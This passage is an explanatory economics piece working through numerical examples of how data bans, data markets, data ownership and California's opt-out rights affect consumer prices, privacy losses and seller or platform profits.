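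In a simplified example, three customers would pay $30, $60 and $100 for a product that costs nothing to make. The third party pays $30 for any record and uses every record with the same intensity. Under a ban, the seller's best price is $60. Two customers buy, and the seller makes $120.

Suppose data use would cost the three customers $10, $25 and $45, so β is positive. If the seller sold the records of the same two customers, it would have to cut the price by $25 to keep the $60 customer. The $100 customer would get the same price cut but lose $45 from data use, ending up $20 worse off. Dworczak and colleagues call this effect on a fixed set of buyers the data-compensation margin. But every extra customer now brings in $30 from the third party, so the seller does better by cutting the price further, to $20, and serving the $30 customer too. This second effect, the participation margin,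 saves the other two customers $15 each. Compared with the ban, the $60 customer is $15 better off and the $100 customer is $5 worse off.

In a data market, the seller would also offer a private version for $65. The $100 customer would buy it and be no better off than under unrestricted sale, while the seller would make another $15.

Now suppose data use costs the three customers $24, $18 and $10, so β is negative. The seller cuts its price by $18 to keep the $60 customer, and the $100 customer, who loses only $10, is $8 better off. Offering a private version would not raise profit here, so the data market and unrestricted sale lead to the same result.

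| Privacy beta | Rule | Price | Gain of the $60 customer | Gain of the $100 customer | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Ban | $60 | $0 | $40 | $120 |
| Positive | Unrestricted sale | $20 | $15 | $35 | $150 |
| Positive | Data market | $20, or $65 for privacy | $15 | $35 | $165 |
| Negative | Unrestricted sale or data market | $42 | $0 | $48 | $144 |

In the full model, when β is negative, a data market is at least as good as a ban for everyone, but customers who value the product most may prefer unrestricted sale because it can give them larger discounts. When β is positive but small, the market is at least as good as unrestricted sale for everyone, though customers who value the product most may prefer a ban. When β is large, the seller may turn away customers with low valuations to charge the others more for privacy, and some people may then be better off under unrestricted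 sale.

A regulator could make some of these comparisons without measuring anyone's privacy losses. With a positive β, the market is better than the ban for everyone if the private version costs no more than the product would under a ban. The example fails this test because the private version costs $65 and the product would cost $60 under a ban. With a negative β, the market is better than unrestricted sale if its cheapest version costs no more than the cheapest version under unrestricted sale. For both tests, the regulator needs to know the price under a rule that may not be in force, which it might learn from a similar market elsewhere.

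California's limit on price differences would change the outcome in the positive case, where the seller charges $45 extra for privacy although the record earns only $30. If the law capped the extra charge at $30 and required the seller to offer a private version, the seller's best prices would be $20 without privacy and $50 with it. The $100 customer would then gain $50, more than under any of the three original rules. The seller would make $150, which is $15 less than without the cap, and every worthwhile sale would still take place. This result depends on the seller reporting the $30 honestly.

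The model's main simplification is that one number, θ, determines what a customer would pay for the product, how much they lose from data use and what their record is worth. Real customers who value a product highly may differ in how much they care about privacy. If θ rises with income, the model implies that poorer consumers benefit most from being offered both a private version and a cheaper one, which partly answers the worry that only the rich will be able to afford privacy.

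### Who should own the data

Laudon wanted people to own the information about themselves. In *The Ownership of Data*, Dosis and Sand-Zantman (2020) find that whether users benefit from owning their data depends on how much it is worth. They study a company whose service generates data as people use it. The owner decides how much data to sell, but only the company can process it, which makes it more valuable. In their model, both the company and its users prefer users to own the data when it is worth little and the company to own it when it is worth a lot.

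For example, suppose a user generates ten units of data, and selling e of them costs the user e²/2 dollars in lost privacy. Each processed unit is worth $4, processing costs $1 per unit, and an unprocessed unit is worth half as much as a processed one. If a company owned the data, it would process and sell all ten units for a profit of $30, and the user would lose $50, for a joint loss of $20. If the user owned the data, they would sell only two unprocessed units for $4 and lose $2 in privacy, for a gain of $2. If a processed unit were worth $12 instead, a company that owned the data would make $110 and the user would still lose $50, for a joint gain of $60. A user who owned it would sell six unprocessed units for $36 and lose $18 in privacy, for a gain of only $18.

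The company cares about the user's loss because it also charges for the service. Users who expect it to sell all their data will pay less or use the service less, so the company can be better off without the right to sell the data.

This result assumes that neither side can make binding promises about how it will process or sell the data. If they could, ownership would not affect the company's profit or the users' gains, because the company would write the same terms into its contracts whoever owned the data and adjust its fees to match. A law that gave users ownership of their data but left the company free to set its fees would not necessarily make users richer.

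### How refusal changes what data is worth

In *The Source of Data Value*, Liu, Lu and Wang (2026) consider an online marketplace that takes a commission from two competing sellers and can also sell them data about customers. A seller may buy the data to increase its sales, or because it fears facing a rival that has the data.

Suppose each seller takes in $100 if neither has the data, $90 if both have it, because they compete harder on price, and $60 if only its rival has it. After a 15% commission, a seller keeps $76.50 of the $90 but only $51 of the $60, so each will pay $25.50 for the data if its rival has it. The marketplace gains $51 in fees and loses $3 in commissions, so it ends up $48 ahead, even though both sellers would be better off if neither had the data.

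A right to refuse can eliminate these defensive payments. Customers who can withhold their data and still buy have no reason to reveal it to the only seller with access, because they would lose some privacy and that seller wouldn't offer them a better deal. The exclusive access is then worthless, a seller who turns down the data still takes in $100, and the marketplace can profit only from data that increases sales. This assumes that customers can buy anonymously, that every customer dislikes disclosure at least slightly, and that sellers can't promise a personal discount in advance.

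In this example, v falls from $48 to $0 because customers can refuse. An estimate published under the old rules would have been a poor guide to what customers could demand under the new ones.

The sellers need not share their gain with customers. When both sellers have data, customers with no strong preference between them may disclose their data to get a better price, and those who stay anonymous are mostly loyal to one seller. In one case from Liu and colleagues, converted here to dollars, customers value the product at $80 before accounting for how well it suits them, and the price for anonymous customers rises from $40 to $54. Capping that price at $40 would protect anonymous customers.

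### Refusal and the price of the service

Californians can refuse to let businesses sell or share their data, and a browser can send the refusal automatically to every site they visit. In October 2026, the California Privacy Protection Agency published amendments to its rules for these signals in *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026). The same month, the ride-hailing company Lyft agreed to pay $1.8 million over claims that its app offered no way to opt out, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview* (2026). Such laws seem to affect what companies tell people. In *PrivAudit* (2026), 77% of large organisations subject to California's privacy law disclosed a way to opt out, compared with 46% of large exempt organisations such as nonprofits and government agencies, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

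The value of a right to refuse depends on what else the platform can charge for. In the running example, suppose sharing costs the user $55 and the service they receive for it is worth $35, so c is $20. The service costs the platform nothing extra to provide. If users could refuse to share and still keep the free service, the platform would have to pay them $55 for their data. It would buy only when v was above $55, and would gain about $10.13 on average. The user would have the service, worth $35, whether or not they shared.

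But a platform that could charge for the service would charge $35. It would then pay $55 for the data when v was high enough, for a net payment of $20, the same amount the user received before. California's limit on price differences would not prevent this, because the platform buys only when v is at least the $55 difference.

| Rule | User's average gain | Platform's average gain |
|---|---|---|
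| No rule, or the platform must publish v | $0 | $32.00 |
| Right to refuse, platform can charge for the service | $0 | $45.13 |
| Right to refuse, service must stay free | $35 | $10.13 |
| Ban on using data, platform can charge for the service | $0 | $35.00 |
| Ban on using data, service must stay free | $35 | $0 |

The right to refuse creates the most surplus, because data changes hands only when it is worth more than the $55 it costs the user. A ban prevents those trades. Under either rule, who gets the gain depends on the price of the service, and the platform does better than before if it can set that price. If a law kept the service free but running it cost $15 per user, a platform that expected $10.13 from each user's data would close it, and users would lose the $35 that the law was meant to give them.
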